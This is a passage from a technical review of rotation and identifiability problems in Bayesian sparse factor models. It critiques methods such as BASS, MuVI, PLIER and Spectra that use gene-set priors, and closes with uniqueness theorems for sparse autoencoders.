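with a gamma prior on αₘₖ and a beta prior on θₘₖ. The switch sⱼₖ is 0 or 1, so a loading is either exactly zero (the spike) or normally distributed (the slab). The precision αₘₖ can remove a factor from a whole source, and θₘₖ controls how many of the source's variables load on it.

Unlike a Laplace prior, a prior with exact zeros also gives probability to whole patterns of zeros, so the data can help choose between patterns even though W and WR still have equal likelihoods. In the first example, the sparse pattern implies that variables 1 and 3 are uncorrelated, which can be checked against the data. That pattern has four free loadings, while the pattern without zeros has eight, one of which the rotation makes redundant, leaving a difference of three. In the usual large-sample approximation, each extra free parameter lowers a pattern's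 odds by a factor of √n for n observations. If the sparse pattern is true, its odds against the full one therefore grow like n^1.5, so a hundred times more data would raise them a thousandfold. Only patterns that fit the same covariances with equally many free parameters would remain tied.

The drawback is the number of patterns, which is 2 to the power of the number of loadings. For 5,000 genes and 10 factors, that is 2⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The horseshoe prior is a continuous alternative:

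w ~ N(0, τ²λ²), λ ~ half-Cauchy

The half-Cauchy is the positive half of a very heavy-tailed distribution. The scale τ is shared by many loadings, while each loading has its own λ. Suppose that τ is 1 and that we measure a loading once, with noise of variance 1. The estimate is then the measurement times 1 − κ, where κ = 1/(1 + λ²). The prior distribution of κ is U-shaped, with a 20% chance of a value below 0.1 and a 20% chance of one above 0.9, twice what an even spread would give. The prior therefore favours leaving a loading nearly alone or nearly removing it over shrinking it by a moderate amount. Large loadings also suffer much less than under a Laplace prior. Going from 10 to 20 lowers the Laplace density by a factor of about 22,000, but the horseshoe density only by about 4. Because the horseshoe is continuous, its preference among the rotations of W is again independent of the number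 of observations. (Priors built from lists of genes often use a regularised version, which also limits the largest loadings.)

BASS, the model of Zhao and colleagues, applies the horseshoe at three levels. They define the prior through a chain of gamma distributions, which with their settings is equivalent to

wⱼₖ ~ N(0, ν g² tₖ² lⱼₖ²)

where g, tₖ and lⱼₖ all follow half-Cauchy distributions and ν is a constant. Each data source has its own set of these scales. A small g shrinks all loadings in the source, a small tₖ removes factor k from it, and a small lⱼₖ brings a single loading close to zero.

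BASS also allows dense factors, for which every lⱼₖ in a source is 1. Zhao and colleagues include them because laboratory batch, sex and ethnicity affect many genes. Without them, the model would have to split these effects among sparse factors. However, a dense factor has only one scale per source, so dense factors in the same sources can be mixed, just as in group factor analysis.

| Prior on the loadings | Rotation of factors from different sources | Rotation of factors from the same source |
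|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal variance for all | no penalty | no penalty |
| Group factor analysis | penalty | none for sparsity |
| Laplace or horseshoe on each loading | penalty | penalty |
| MOFA | penalty | penalty |
| BASS, sparse factors | penalty | penalty |
| BASS, dense factors | penalty | none for sparsity |

### Does the BASS prior resolve the rotation?

Zhao and colleagues state that their prior addresses rotation because it disfavors rotated matrices without zeros. Their simulations partly support this. They generated data from two, four or ten sources, with about 90% of the loadings in each sparse factor set to zero. BASS recovered the sparse loadings better than the competing methods at almost every sample size, while group factor analysis did poorly even when given the correct number of factors.

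In the simplest simulation, with 200 training samples, group factor analysis and BASS with a good starting point still predicted one source from the other about equally well. Their mean squared errors were 0.88 and 0.87, so prediction error could not have shown which method had the right factors.

The comparison favours BASS, since the simulated loadings were as sparse as its prior assumes. Zhao and colleagues scored the sparse loadings with an index that penalises rotation, but they scored the dense loadings with one that gives the same score to any rotation. This leaves the dense factors untested, so their claim holds at most for the sparse factors.

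Even for these, the fitting algorithm may not find the solution the prior favours. BASS uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the factor values and updating the loadings until the posterior density stops rising. Zhao and colleagues ran it 20 times on each simulation, from three kinds of starting point, and counted how many true factors it identified.

| Simulation | Random start | Start from 50 sampling steps | Start from 20 rotating steps |
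|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sources, sparse factors | 79% | 99% | 92% |
| 2 sources, sparse and dense | 61% | 94% | 86% |
| 4 sources, sparse factors | 50% | 79% | 74% |
| 4 sources, sparse and dense | 63% | 86% | 83% |
| 10 sources, sparse factors | 17% | 87% | 67% |
| 10 sources, sparse and dense | 14% | 60% | 63% |

The rotation steps use the same freedom that causes the problem. They temporarily allow the factors to be correlated, estimate the correlations, and then transform the loadings so that the factors are uncorrelated again. This changes the prior density but not the likelihood, so the algorithm can move between distant solutions that fit equally well. Ordinary EM would have to pass through worse solutions to move between them.

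A low percentage in the first column doesn't contradict the claim about the prior, because the true factors may still have the highest posterior density. Researchers can run the algorithm many times and keep the result with the highest density. But on real data they can't check whether a better solution exists, and with ten sources even runs from good starting points missed 13% to 40% of the factors.

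### Equivalent modes and local ones

A sparse prior does not determine the order or signs of the factors, so the posterior has many equally high peaks, or modes. K factors have K! orders and 2ᴷ combinations of signs, which gives 8 equivalent modes for two factors and 46,080 for six.

This is a problem for Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which approximates the posterior by drawing a long sequence of samples from it. Researchers usually average these samples. If the two factors in the first example swap places halfway through, every loading averages 0.5 and the two columns look identical. If the signs also flip at random, every average is zero.

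Foo and Shim (2021), in *A Comparison of Bayesian Inference Techniques for Sparse Factor Analysis*, found that their sampler rarely switched labels or signs within a run. The sampler updates the loadings while holding the factor values fixed, then updates the factor values while holding the loadings fixed. Flipping a factor's sign requires changing both, and with hundreds of variables, a state where only one has flipped is extremely unlikely. Each run usually stays near one mode, but labels and signs can differ between runs, so Foo and Shim match them before combining runs.

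Matching cannot help if the runs have found modes that are not equivalent. Foo and Shim simulated data with 800 variables, 100 samples and six factors, one of them dense, and used a spike-and-slab prior. At a moderate noise level, three of five MCMC runs recovered the structure well, while the other two had not converged after 200,000 steps and more than two hours. They also tried variational inference, the method MOFA uses, which approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution. All ten variational runs converged in about ten seconds, but to different local optima. The run with the best value of the fitting criterion was about as accurate as the best MCMC run.

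With more noise, two of the five MCMC runs recovered the sparsest factor, but none of the ten variational runs did, so agreement among the variational runs would have been misleading. Variational inference also tends to describe only one mode and to understate the uncertainty around it, so its output does not show that other solutions exist.

### Estimating the covariance and aligning the draws afterwards

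Many statisticians estimate the covariance matrix, which is the same for every rotation of the factors, rather than relying on the prior to choose a rotation. If they also want to interpret the factors, they align the posterior draws by rotating them afterward.

Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering*, take this approach even though their prior allows exact zeros. Their model starts with M candidate columns, each with a spike-and-slab prior on its entries, and can merge columns by making them exactly equal. They prove that the posterior for the covariance matrix concentrates around the truth at the rate √(M s₀ log n / n), where s₀ is the largest number of nonzero loadings in a column. They have no such result for the individual loadings and suggest Procrustes rotation for interpreting them.

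Procrustes rotation takes each draw Wₜ and finds the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises

‖WₜQ − W*‖²

where W* is a reference matrix. *Bayesian integrative factor analysis methods, with application in nutrition and genomics data* (2025) uses it to give the factors consistent labels and directions across draws. However, W* determines the direction. If the reference is the 45-degree rotation of the true loadings, all draws will line up with that rotation, and their average will look precise. The agreement between aligned draws therefore cannot show that the axes are right. The same applies to the loading errors that Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya report from their simulations, because they align the loadings before measuring the error.

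Their model also numbers the distinct columns by first appearance. They say this resolves label switching, but it does so only while each candidate column keeps the same factor. If three candidates hold the factors A, A and B in one draw and B, A and A in a later one, number 1 changes from A to B. On gene data from 97 breast tumours, Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya found that the assignment of candidates to factors varied between runs, but independent runs recovered the same eight factors, which is better evidence for the factors than the numbering is.

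Another kind of alignment chooses the axes from the loadings themselves. *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020) applies varimax to every draw, then reorders the columns and flips their signs to bring each draw close to a common reference. It updates the reference as it aligns the draws. *Efficiently resolving rotational ambiguity in Bayesian matrix sampling with matching* (2021) speeds up the second step by matching columns greedily, which makes it practical for hundreds of factors. Because varimax chooses the axes, the result depends on whether the true loadings have the simple structure that varimax is designed to find.

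Aligning posterior draws can also destroy the sparsity that the prior imposed, since a general rotation turns zeros into nonzero loadings. *Generalized infinite factorization models* (2021) raises this objection and instead reports the single draw with the highest posterior density, which keeps the zeros but doesn't measure their uncertainty. If the prior has already fixed the axes, reordering columns and flipping signs is enough to align the draws, and this keeps the zeros.

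Post-processing can also worsen the fit. *Tree-Embedded Bayesian Factor Models for Multidimensional Categorical Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of factors and then applies varimax rotation. In preliminary simulations, the processed results were often further from the true distributions, sometimes noticeably. The paper attributes this to the dropped factors, since rotation alone would leave the fit unchanged, and recommends using the processed factors only as a readable summary of the full model.

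## Priors built from noisy feature sets

A sparse prior can determine the factor axes without showing what each factor represents. Someone must then inspect the largest loadings in each column and decide whether the factor reflects, for example, the cell cycle, an immune response or a laboratory artefact. In genetics, much of the knowledge needed for this decision is already available as prior feature sets in databases such as MSigDB, Reactome and KEGG, which list the genes that biologists expect to work together in each of several hundred pathways. A model that uses these lists during fitting can link a factor to a named pathway. But the lists include some wrong genes and omit some right ones, and many come from a different tissue than the one under study, so the model must be able to revise them based on the data.

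### Gene sets as fallible measurements

Buettner, Pratanwanich and colleagues (2017), in *f-scLVM*, built such a prior for single-cell data, where each observation is the gene activity of one cell. They start from the spike-and-slab prior, in which a switch sⱼₖ determines whether gene j loads on factor k. Each switch is on or off with equal prior probability, and the database entry counts as a noisy measurement of it:

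| | Probability that the gene is on the list | Probability that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Gene truly loads on the factor | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Gene does not load on the factor | 0.001 | 0.999 |

For a gene on the list, one such measurement gives odds of 990 to 1 that the switch is on. For a gene not on the list, the odds are about 100 to 1 that it is off. With these settings, adding a gene to a factor takes less evidence than removing one.

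A prior usually matters less as data accumulate. Buettner and colleagues prevent this by counting the database entry once for every cell, which keeps its weight relative to the expression data the same in small and large studies. The drawback is that more cells do not help correct a wrong list. A gene that follows a pathway only weakly stays out of the factor, however many cells there are, if the average cell provides less evidence for the link than the list provides against it.

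The model also has factors that aren't tied to a gene list. By default, three of these are dense, meaning that each gene has a prior probability of 0.99 of loading on each of them. They are meant to absorb technical effects, such as the number of genes detected in a cell. Researchers can also add sparse ones, for which that probability is 0.01, to capture biology that the database doesn't cover.

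The model selected five of 44 pathways as relevant in 182 mouse stem cells whose stage in the cell cycle was known. Two of these, the G2/M checkpoint and the P53 pathway, separated the cells by stage. The model also added the genes Anln and Kif20a, both known regulators of the cell cycle, to the checkpoint factor. These plausible additions are encouraging, but two genes are too few to tell us much about the error rate. In a better test, Buettner and colleagues simulated 50 data sets for each of 44 settings, with up to half of a pathway's genes missing from its list and up to 10% wrong entries. The model corrected the lists very well when at most 10% of the genes were affected, and less well as the errors increased.

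### A price for every loading outside the set

f-scLVM handles a single data source. Qoku and Buettner (2022), in *Encoding Domain Knowledge in Multi-view Latent Variable Models*, extended the idea to several sources with a model called MuVI, and replaced the switches with a continuous prior. Like BASS, this prior has a half-Cauchy scale for each data source, each factor in a source and each single loading.

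The plain horseshoe would use the product of the three scales, γⱼₖ, as the standard deviation of the loading. MuVI uses the regularised horseshoe, which adds a slab width cⱼₖ:

wⱼₖ ~ N(0, c²γ² / (c² + γ²))

If γ is much smaller than the slab width c, the variance is close to γ² and c has little effect. If γ is much larger, the variance is close to c², so c limits how large the loading can easily become.

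The feature sets enter through c. Its square has an inverse-gamma prior with both parameters equal to ½, and a multiplier α scales c. α is 1 for variables in the set of factor k and smaller for all others. Qoku and Buettner found that 0.03 worked best among the four smaller values they tried. Setting c to zero would exclude a variable from the factor, but a small positive c only makes a large loading unlikely.

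The price is easy to work out when the other scales are large. The loading is then normal with variance c², and a normal variable whose variance has this inverse-gamma distribution follows a Cauchy distribution. With the multiplier, its density is

p(w) = α / (π(α² + w²))

The prior density at w = 1 is 0.159 for α = 1 and 0.0095 for α = 0.03. A loading of 1 is therefore about 17 times less probable outside the set than inside it, a difference of 2.8 nats (one nat is a factor of about 2.7).

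For a feature outside the set, MuVI's log prior density is 7.0 nats lower at a loading of 1 than at 0. For a feature inside the set, it is only 0.7 nats lower. If the noise variance is 1 and the factor's values are known, including a true loading of 1 raises the log-likelihood by 0.5 nats per sample on average, so about 14 samples are enough to overcome the 7.0-nat penalty. A true loading of 0.2 has a smaller penalty, 3.8 nats, but including it gains only about 0.02 nats per sample, so it needs about 200 samples. Because MuVI's penalty is fixed while the evidence grows with the number of samples, enough data will eventually correct any omission, unlike in f-scLVM.

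Often only some of the sources have lists. Pathway databases, for instance, cover genes but not microRNAs. Qoku and Buettner give every loading in the sources without lists α = 0.03, rather than the α = 1 that the lack of prior knowledge would suggest. They found that unrestricted sources converged very early in training and could not "unlearn" a poor structure afterwards. The small α does not express a belief about microRNAs, but is meant to help the optimisation by holding these sources back until the informed source has shaped the shared factors.

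### What the lists add in simulations

Qoku and Buettner tested MuVI on simulated data with 200 samples, four sources of 400 variables each, and 15 factors, one for every possible combination of sources. Between 85% and 95% of the loadings were zero, and the others came from a normal distribution. They then replaced some of the correct variables in each factor's prior list with incorrect ones. At 50% noise, half of each list was wrong and half of the factor's true variables were missing.

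The table shows averages over five data sets. Precision is the share of reported nonzero loadings that are truly nonzero, recall is the share of truly nonzero loadings that the method reports, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The autoencoder has a nonlinear encoder and a sparse linear decoder.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group factor analysis | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.916 | 0.402 |
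| MOFA | 0.331 | 0.541 | 0.914 | 0.672 |
| Autoencoder | 0.325 | 0.692 | 0.964 | 0.805 |
| BASS | 0.543 | 0.944 | 0.899 | 0.920 |
| MuVI, no lists | 0.323 | 0.933 | 0.995 | 0.962 |
| MuVI, one source, 50% noise | 0.322 | 0.966 | 0.996 | 0.981 |
| MuVI, one source, 10% noise | 0.322 | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| MuVI, three sources, 10% noise | 0.322 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.986 |

The lists help a little, raising F1 from 0.962 to 0.981, almost entirely through better precision. This gain is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.03 between runs without lists. MuVI has most of its advantage over the other methods even when it has no lists. Without them, its F1 is already so high that these data are too easy to show how much good lists could contribute. Larger sources did not make the task harder, as MuVI without lists reached 0.971 with 10,000 variables per source and still only 200 samples.

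For all of these scores, Qoku and Buettner first reordered the estimated factors by matching each one to the true factor it most resembled. In a second experiment without this step, they gave MuVI lists for one source and compared each factor directly with the true factor its list was supposed to describe. The median F1 stayed close to 1 up to about 70% noise and fell to 0.62 at 80%. At 90% and above, the factors no longer had the right names. After reordering, though, they still matched the true structure, even when every entry in every list was wrong.

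### Names or axes?

Qoku and Buettner conclude that feature sets "result in identifiable factors". In their experiments, however, the sets mainly determine which factor gets which name.

The Cauchy formula shows why. Take a variable whose true loadings are 1 on factor 1 and 0 on factor 2. We could mix the two factors by the 45-degree rotation, which changes both loadings to 0.71 (ignoring signs), or swap the factors. The table gives the drop in log prior density for each, with α = 0.03 outside the sets and the other scales large.

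| Lists that contain the variable | Cost of mixing the factors | Cost of swapping them |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 only (correct) | 6.0 nats | 6.3 nats |
| Neither | 5.6 nats | 0 |
| Both | 0.1 nats | 0 |
| Factor 2 only (wrong) | −0.3 nats | −6.3 nats |

The prior penalises mixing almost as strongly for a variable on neither list as for one on the correct list. A Cauchy density with a small α has a sharp peak at zero, so it favours one large loading and one zero over two medium loadings. Setting α to 0.03 for every loading, without any lists, would have the same effect. Being on the correct list adds only 0.4 nats to the penalty against mixing, but 6.3 nats to the penalty against swapping. A variable on the wrong list strongly favours a swap but barely favours a mixture. As errors in the lists increase, the factors' names therefore become unreliable long before their axes do, as in the simulation.

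The same reasoning roughly predicts the noise level at which naming fails. A factor loads on about 10% of the variables in each source where it is active, so a random list of the same length would contain about 10% of the factor's true variables. At 80% noise, a list still contains 20% of them. At 90% noise, it contains no more than a random list would, so no method could infer the name from it.

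In an appendix, Qoku and Buettner relate their result to pure variables, counting the variables that appeared on only one list and were correctly placed there. Two such variables were enough for a factor to match its list. They see this as agreeing with Anderson and Rubin's theory, and add that the model is unidentifiable at 100% noise, where no pure variables remain in the lists. But Anderson and Rubin's conditions concern the true loadings, which are the same whatever the lists contain. With eight factors active in each source, about 19 of a factor's 40 variables there are pure, which is why MuVI could recover the factors from entirely wrong lists. The appendix measures how many correct entries are needed to attach the right name to a factor when the factors are not reordered.

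Seven of the fifteen factors do not enter the informed source, so no list for that source can distinguish between them. Yet the scores in the other three sources were close to 1 without reordering, which is hard to explain even as naming. Something other than correct lists must have fixed the order of these seven factors.

Lists could help more to identify the axes if pathways shared many genes. Suppose most genes load equally on two factors. A generic sparse prior would wrongly favour rotating the factors so that these genes load on only one of them, by 5.6 nats per gene. If both lists correctly include the shared genes, this preference falls to 0.1 nats per gene. In the simulation, two factors active in the same source shared only about four of its 400 variables, so this case hardly arose.

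Wrong lists are also harmless only if the prior is weak enough. Qoku and Buettner varied both the noise and α:

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.03 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, correct lists | 0.321 | 0.322 | 0.328 |
| Reconstruction error, 50% noise | 0.321 | 0.322 | 0.339 |
| Reconstruction error, wholly wrong lists | 0.321 | 0.328 | 0.393 |

At α = 0.01, wrong lists raised the error by a fifth, and MuVI missed many true loadings, especially in the sources without lists. A researcher who trusts a database too much can therefore lose real structure as well as the factors' names.

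### Prostate tumours and the androgen factor

Qoku and Buettner also applied MuVI to the Cancer Genome Atlas, with more than 11,000 tumour samples from 33 types of cancer. The four data sources were DNA methylation, gene activity, microRNAs and proteins. Only the first two had gene sets, 360 in all, with a median of 30 genes per set. Training took less than 12 minutes on one graphics processor.

One of the sets describes the response to androgens, the male hormones that drive many prostate cancers. Qoku and Buettner used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well the corresponding factor separated prostate tumours from all others. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen prostate tumour has a higher factor value than a randomly chosen tumour of another type, so 0.5 is chance. MuVI's androgen factor reached 0.910. Qoku and Buettner fitted BASS, MOFA and the autoencoder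 without gene sets, then labelled the factors by checking which sets were overrepresented among the large loadings. The factors labelled as androgen response had AUCs between 0.553 and 0.821.

This shows that a named factor from MuVI can be more useful than one given the same name afterwards, but not that the other methods found worse factors overall. When Qoku and Buettner clustered the tumours by all their factor values, MuVI, MOFA and the autoencoder recovered the known cancer types about equally well. The other models may have contained the same information about prostate tumours under a different label, or spread over several factors.

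The comparison also covers only two pathways, androgen response and melanin production, which Qoku and Buettner chose after a test on MuVI's own factors had linked them to particular cancers. A high AUC for prostate cancer is only indirect evidence that the factor measures androgen response, because prostate tissue has many characteristic genes and a factor that just detected prostate tissue would also score well. An obvious baseline would be the average activity of the genes on the androgen list, which requires no factor model. If that average also reached 0.9, the advantage over the other methods would come from having the list rather than from how MuVI uses it.

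### Errors that are not random

The simulations placed errors at random across the variables. Errors in real lists are more systematic, and systematic errors can do more harm at the same error rate.

Many pathways share genes. A gene on the lists of two factors does almost nothing to separate those factors or to decide their names, as the table of costs shows. Two lists of 30 genes with 25 in common therefore have just five informative genes each. In f-scLVM's simulations, which included overlaps of up to 70%, the model's advantage over other methods was largest when the lists overlapped heavily. The competing methods that used gene sets scored each set separately and so counted shared genes twice, whereas a joint model has to divide a shared gene's activity among its factors.

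Systematic errors can also move a name to the wrong factor. With random errors, the wrong entries on a list are spread over many factors, so the right factor remains the best match until 80% to 90% of the entries are wrong. If two lists have exchanged genes, however, all the wrong entries on each belong to the other factor. Each correct entry then contributes 6.3 nats against swapping the names and each wrong entry 6.3 nats in favour, so the names are swapped once more than half of the entries are wrong. Buettner and colleagues simulated such exchanges between active pathways, but for at most 25% of the genes.

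Exchanges like these could arise when a researcher uses a gene set that was defined in a different cell type. Kunes, Walle and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised discovery of interpretable gene programs from single-cell data*, describe prior information as "invariably imperfect in systematic ways". They point out that whole pathways may be inactive in a given data set, others may be missing from the database, and the same pathway can involve different genes in different tissues.

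The data can also cause confusion between factors. Buettner and colleagues warn that if cells in different stages of the cell cycle also tend to be of different types, their model may combine the two differences in a single factor. For example, if most dividing cells in a sample are immune cells, the immune genes rise and fall with the cell-cycle genes, which is good statistical grounds for adding them to the cell-cycle factor. Better gene lists would help only if they included the immune genes under another factor.

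### When the content drifts and the name stays

If a strong source of variation, such as cell type, has no feature set in the prior, a named factor that explains little else can come to represent it. The improved fit to the data outweighs the prior's penalty on the new loadings, the old loadings shrink, and the factor keeps its original name.

This problem does not show up in the model's fit. In MuVI's simulation at α = 0.03, the reconstruction error was 0.322 with correct lists and 0.328 with wholly wrong ones, even though all the factors in the second case had misleading names. MOFA, whose factors had no names, had a slightly higher error of 0.331.

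Comparing the loadings with the list is a better check. For the 20 most relevant factors in a sample of 3,005 brain cells, f-scLVM on average added genes equal to 10% of the list and removed 3%. These changes seem small enough to keep the factors' names. One factor, named after muscle contraction, gained 13 genes and separated two groups of blood-vessel cells. Several of the 13 were known markers of the smooth muscle in vessel walls, so the revised factor may well be a better description than the original list.

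Buettner and colleagues treat very large changes as a sign that concepts are missing. If any factor gains or loses as many genes as its list contains, their software adds five unnamed sparse factors to capture the unlisted variation and fits the model again. This threshold is so high that a factor with a list of 30 genes could gain 29 others without triggering it, and nearly half of its genes would then come from outside the pathway. Counting genes also ignores their weights, even though a few new genes with large loadings can dominate a factor whose list is otherwise intact.

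For the cancer data, Qoku and Buettner compared each factor's loadings with its gene list using a t-test adjusted for correlations among the listed genes. Such a test can show that the listed genes still matter to the factor, but it cannot rule out that another process matters more.

### Naming a factor by the sets it matches

Both f-scLVM and MuVI assign each list to a factor before fitting. The alternative is to encourage factors to resemble some set or other and let the fit determine which one. Mao, Zaslavsky and colleagues (2019), in *Pathway-Level Information ExtractoR (PLIER) for gene expression data*, introduced a widely used method of this kind. It arranges the observations as columns of a matrix X, their codes as columns of Z, and the lists as columns of a matrix C of zeros and ones. It then minimises

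‖X − WZ‖² + λ₁‖W − CU‖² + λ₂‖Z‖² + λ₃‖U‖₁

where U and W may not contain negative entries. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second pulls each column of W towards a weighted sum of gene sets, and U holds the weights. The last term keeps most of these weights at zero, so that a factor uses few sets or none. A column of W that fits no combination of sets can still exist if it improves the reconstruction enough.

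Renumbering the factors, along with the corresponding columns of U, leaves this objective unchanged. A factor's name is therefore a result of the fit, and the developers describe it as PLIER's "best guess". If a factor's content changes, its name can change too.

The original software adjusted λ₃ during training until a target share of the factors, such as 70%, were linked to at least one pathway, so the researcher effectively chose how many factors would be named (Subirana-Granés, Nandi and colleagues, 2025, *PLIERv2*). The new version chooses λ₃ separately for each factor by cross-validation, so all, some or none of the factors can be linked to pathways.

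It also fits the model to convergence before adding any gene sets. Subirana-Granés and colleagues justify this by noting that the sets have little influence early in fitting, when the factors change most. So here too, the sets contribute mostly to the factors' names. The axes depend largely on the requirement that W contain no negative loadings, which excludes the rotation in the six-gene example because W′ has negative entries, but does not guarantee a unique solution in general.

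PLIER tests the names it gives factors by withholding the pathway memberships of 10% of the genes during fitting, then checking whether the withheld members have larger loadings than other genes. If a factor named after fat cells also has large loadings for fat-cell genes whose membership was withheld, this supports the name with evidence that was not used in fitting. The test would catch many cases of drift, but it could miss systematic errors in a gene list because the withheld part shares them.

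The new version produced more factors with high scores on this test than the old one, using the same gene sets and the same data from 17,382 samples of 54 human tissues. Some of the names differed noticeably between the versions. The old version linked the factor that best matched fat tissue to fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, while the new one linked it to fat cells. For the testis factor, one of the old version's main gene sets came from kidney cells, while the new version linked the factor to sperm-producing cells. Without the tissue labels, nobody would have had an obvious reason to doubt the old names, because a working algorithm had produced them.

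### Gene pairs in place of gene sets

Spectra, the method of Kunes and colleagues, turns the gene sets into a graph that connects two genes if they appear in the same set. Its objective favors similar loadings for connected genes. Spectra also estimates how often the graph contains false connections or lacks true ones, so it can ignore connections that the data do not support. Sets that overlap almost completely become nearly the same cluster in the graph, so a single factor can represent both.

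Each factor also has a weight, estimated from the data, that controls how much it depends on the graph. When the weight is near zero, the factor can describe a concept that is not in any list. This addresses missing concepts within a single fit, whereas f-scLVM addresses them only after a named factor has changed so much that it no longer resembles its original concept.

Kunes and colleagues applied Spectra to 97,863 immune cells from breast tumours, using a collection of immunological gene sets. Of the 197 resulting factors, 171 depended substantially on the graph, and these generally shared more than half of their genes with one of the sets. The other 26 were new, including one that described a programme of tissue invasion in macrophages and was associated with resistance to immunotherapy. Similar factors appeared in a second breast cancer data set and in a collection of lung cancer studies.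 Recurrence in independent patients is much stronger evidence for a new factor than a good fit to the original data.

Kunes and colleagues removed 30% of the genes from 20 sets to test whether Spectra could recover them. It recovered many more than Slalom, the software version of f-scLVM. For the targets of the gene MYC, Spectra placed 7 of the 33 removed genes among the 50 with the highest loadings, while Slalom did not find the factor. This is far better than chance, but most of the removed genes were not in the top 50.

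Another experiment used blood cells from three donors, stimulated with three substances. Spectra found the expected factor for each substance in the right cells, but Slalom and expiMap, a neural network that also uses gene sets, did not. Spectra has an important advantage in this comparison because it uses cell-type labels, which the researcher must supply in advance, to restrict some factors to one cell type and adjust the others for differences between types. The result is good evidence for the whole method, but it can't show whether a graph is a better prior than a spike-and-slab.

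| Method | How the sets enter | When a factor gets its name | Main check on the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-scLVM | As noisy measurements of which loadings are nonzero | Before fitting | Number of genes gained and lost |
| MuVI | As a wider slab for listed variables | Before fitting | Test of the loadings against the list |
| PLIER | As a penalty on the distance from sums of sets | During fitting | Genes with withheld memberships |
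| Spectra | As connections between pairs of genes | After fitting, from the overlap | Overlap and withheld genes |

The November 2025 preprint *MOFA-FLEX* presents a general framework for factor models. According to its documentation, users can combine features from methods including MOFA, MuVI and non-negative factorisation. One of its examples, *Incorporating prior knowledge in a multi-omic multi-group setting*, uses gene sets and non-negative loadings to separate immune-cell programmes from batch effects in mouse tissue.

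Another example, *Pathway-informed integration of bulk TCGA-BRCA multi-omics*, uses gene sets to tie breast tumour factors to pathways in the gene activity data, but not in the protein data. The first of its four checks is that the factors recover the pathways used in the prior, which a strong enough prior would ensure on almost any data. The other three compare the factors with information that did not come from the gene sets: tumour subtypes, patient survival and protein measurements. Agreement with the protein measurements is probably the best evidence that the factors are named correctly, because a factor that no longer matched its pathway would not be expected to involve that pathway's proteins.

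## Uniqueness theorems for sparse autoencoders

Classical sparse coding theorems assume that a search finds a k-sparse code that reconstructs each observation. An SAE's encoder instead computes a code in a single step. This code may not be the best one for the SAE's dictionary, and two SAEs with the same dictionary can have different encoders. A uniqueness theorem for SAEs therefore has to cover the encoder as well as the dictionary. It also has to allow for reconstruction errors, which are large in practice.

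### What a one-step encoder misses

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three atoms in the plane, 120 degrees apart: a₁ = (0, 1), a₂ = (0.87, −0.5) and a₃ = (−0.87, −0.5). The true code is (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), which produces the point (0.17, 0.3). The encoder takes the inner product of this point with each atom, giving 0.3, 0 and −0.3, and sets negative values to zero. The resulting code is (0.3, 0, 0), which is missing two of the three features.

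Part of this loss is unavoidable. The three atoms sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every entry of the true code leaves the point unchanged, and no method could distinguish (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) from (0.4, 0.2, 0). But an exact solver would return (0.4, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs the point perfectly. The encoder does not find this code because the negative overlap between a₁ and a₂ cancels the signal from a₂.

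An encoder can also underestimate a feature's activation. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the true code is (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). The last two features nearly cancel, so the input is (0.5, 0.2) and the encoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature is the strongest in the true code but weaker than the first in the encoder's output. The squared error in the code is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, but the training loss does not reflect this error because the reconstruction is exact.

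Cui and colleagues assume that the true features are independent and that the encoder is the transpose of the dictionary. They state that if the atoms form opposite pairs or polygons, as in these examples, the true dictionary minimises the SAE's loss, even though its codes are wrong. As the features become extremely sparse, almost every non-empty observation has a single active feature, so nothing interferes with it and the codes become exact. Cui and colleagues also state that this solution is unique if the SAE has one hidden unit per feature.

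These results apply only when no two atoms have a positive inner product, and at most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this. For the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, the limit is 1,536 features, fewer than the 4,096 atoms in the SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained.

The loss also has no sparsity penalty. If the activation function only removes negative values, four units that point up, down, left and right reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, whatever the true features are. An SAE with one spare unit could therefore do better on the triangle example than the supposedly optimal solution. Rotating the four units by 45 degrees also leaves the error at zero, so the solution isn't unique even when the true features point up, down, left and right.

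As a remedy, Cui and colleagues give less weight to errors in coordinates that many features share. They report that this makes the learned features more interpretable. Reweighting cannot help in the shrinking example, because the error there is zero under any weights.

### An unknown number of features

Nobody knows how many features a language model uses, so a useful theorem should compare dictionaries of different sizes. Chen and colleagues call a dictionary ε-identifiable if every competing dictionary is either nearly the same or a finer version of it. This means we can sort the competing dictionary's atoms into separate groups, one for each true atom, so that some non-negative combination of each group has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε with its true atom. The true dictionary is then the smallest one that fits, but a larger one could, for example, have separate atoms for "bird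 in flight" and "bird at rest" instead of one for "bird".

They prove that ε goes to zero as the number of features n grows, under these conditions:

- Each observation has only a few active features.
- The nonzero entries of each feature are not tiny on average.
- The atoms are nearly orthogonal.
- Among the observations that contain one feature, the share that also contains any particular other feature is far below 1/√n.

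Intuitively, the average of all observations that contain a given feature points almost exactly along that feature's atom, because every other feature is present in only a small share of them. The theorem compares only factorisations that meet all its conditions, so the guarantee applies to a trained SAE only if the SAE meets them too.

The limit on co-occurrence is severe. With 4,096 features, 1/√n is 1.6%, but "country" occurs with "noun" almost every time. The limit also seems to matter in practice. In a simulation with 256 features, the share of features that the SAE recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

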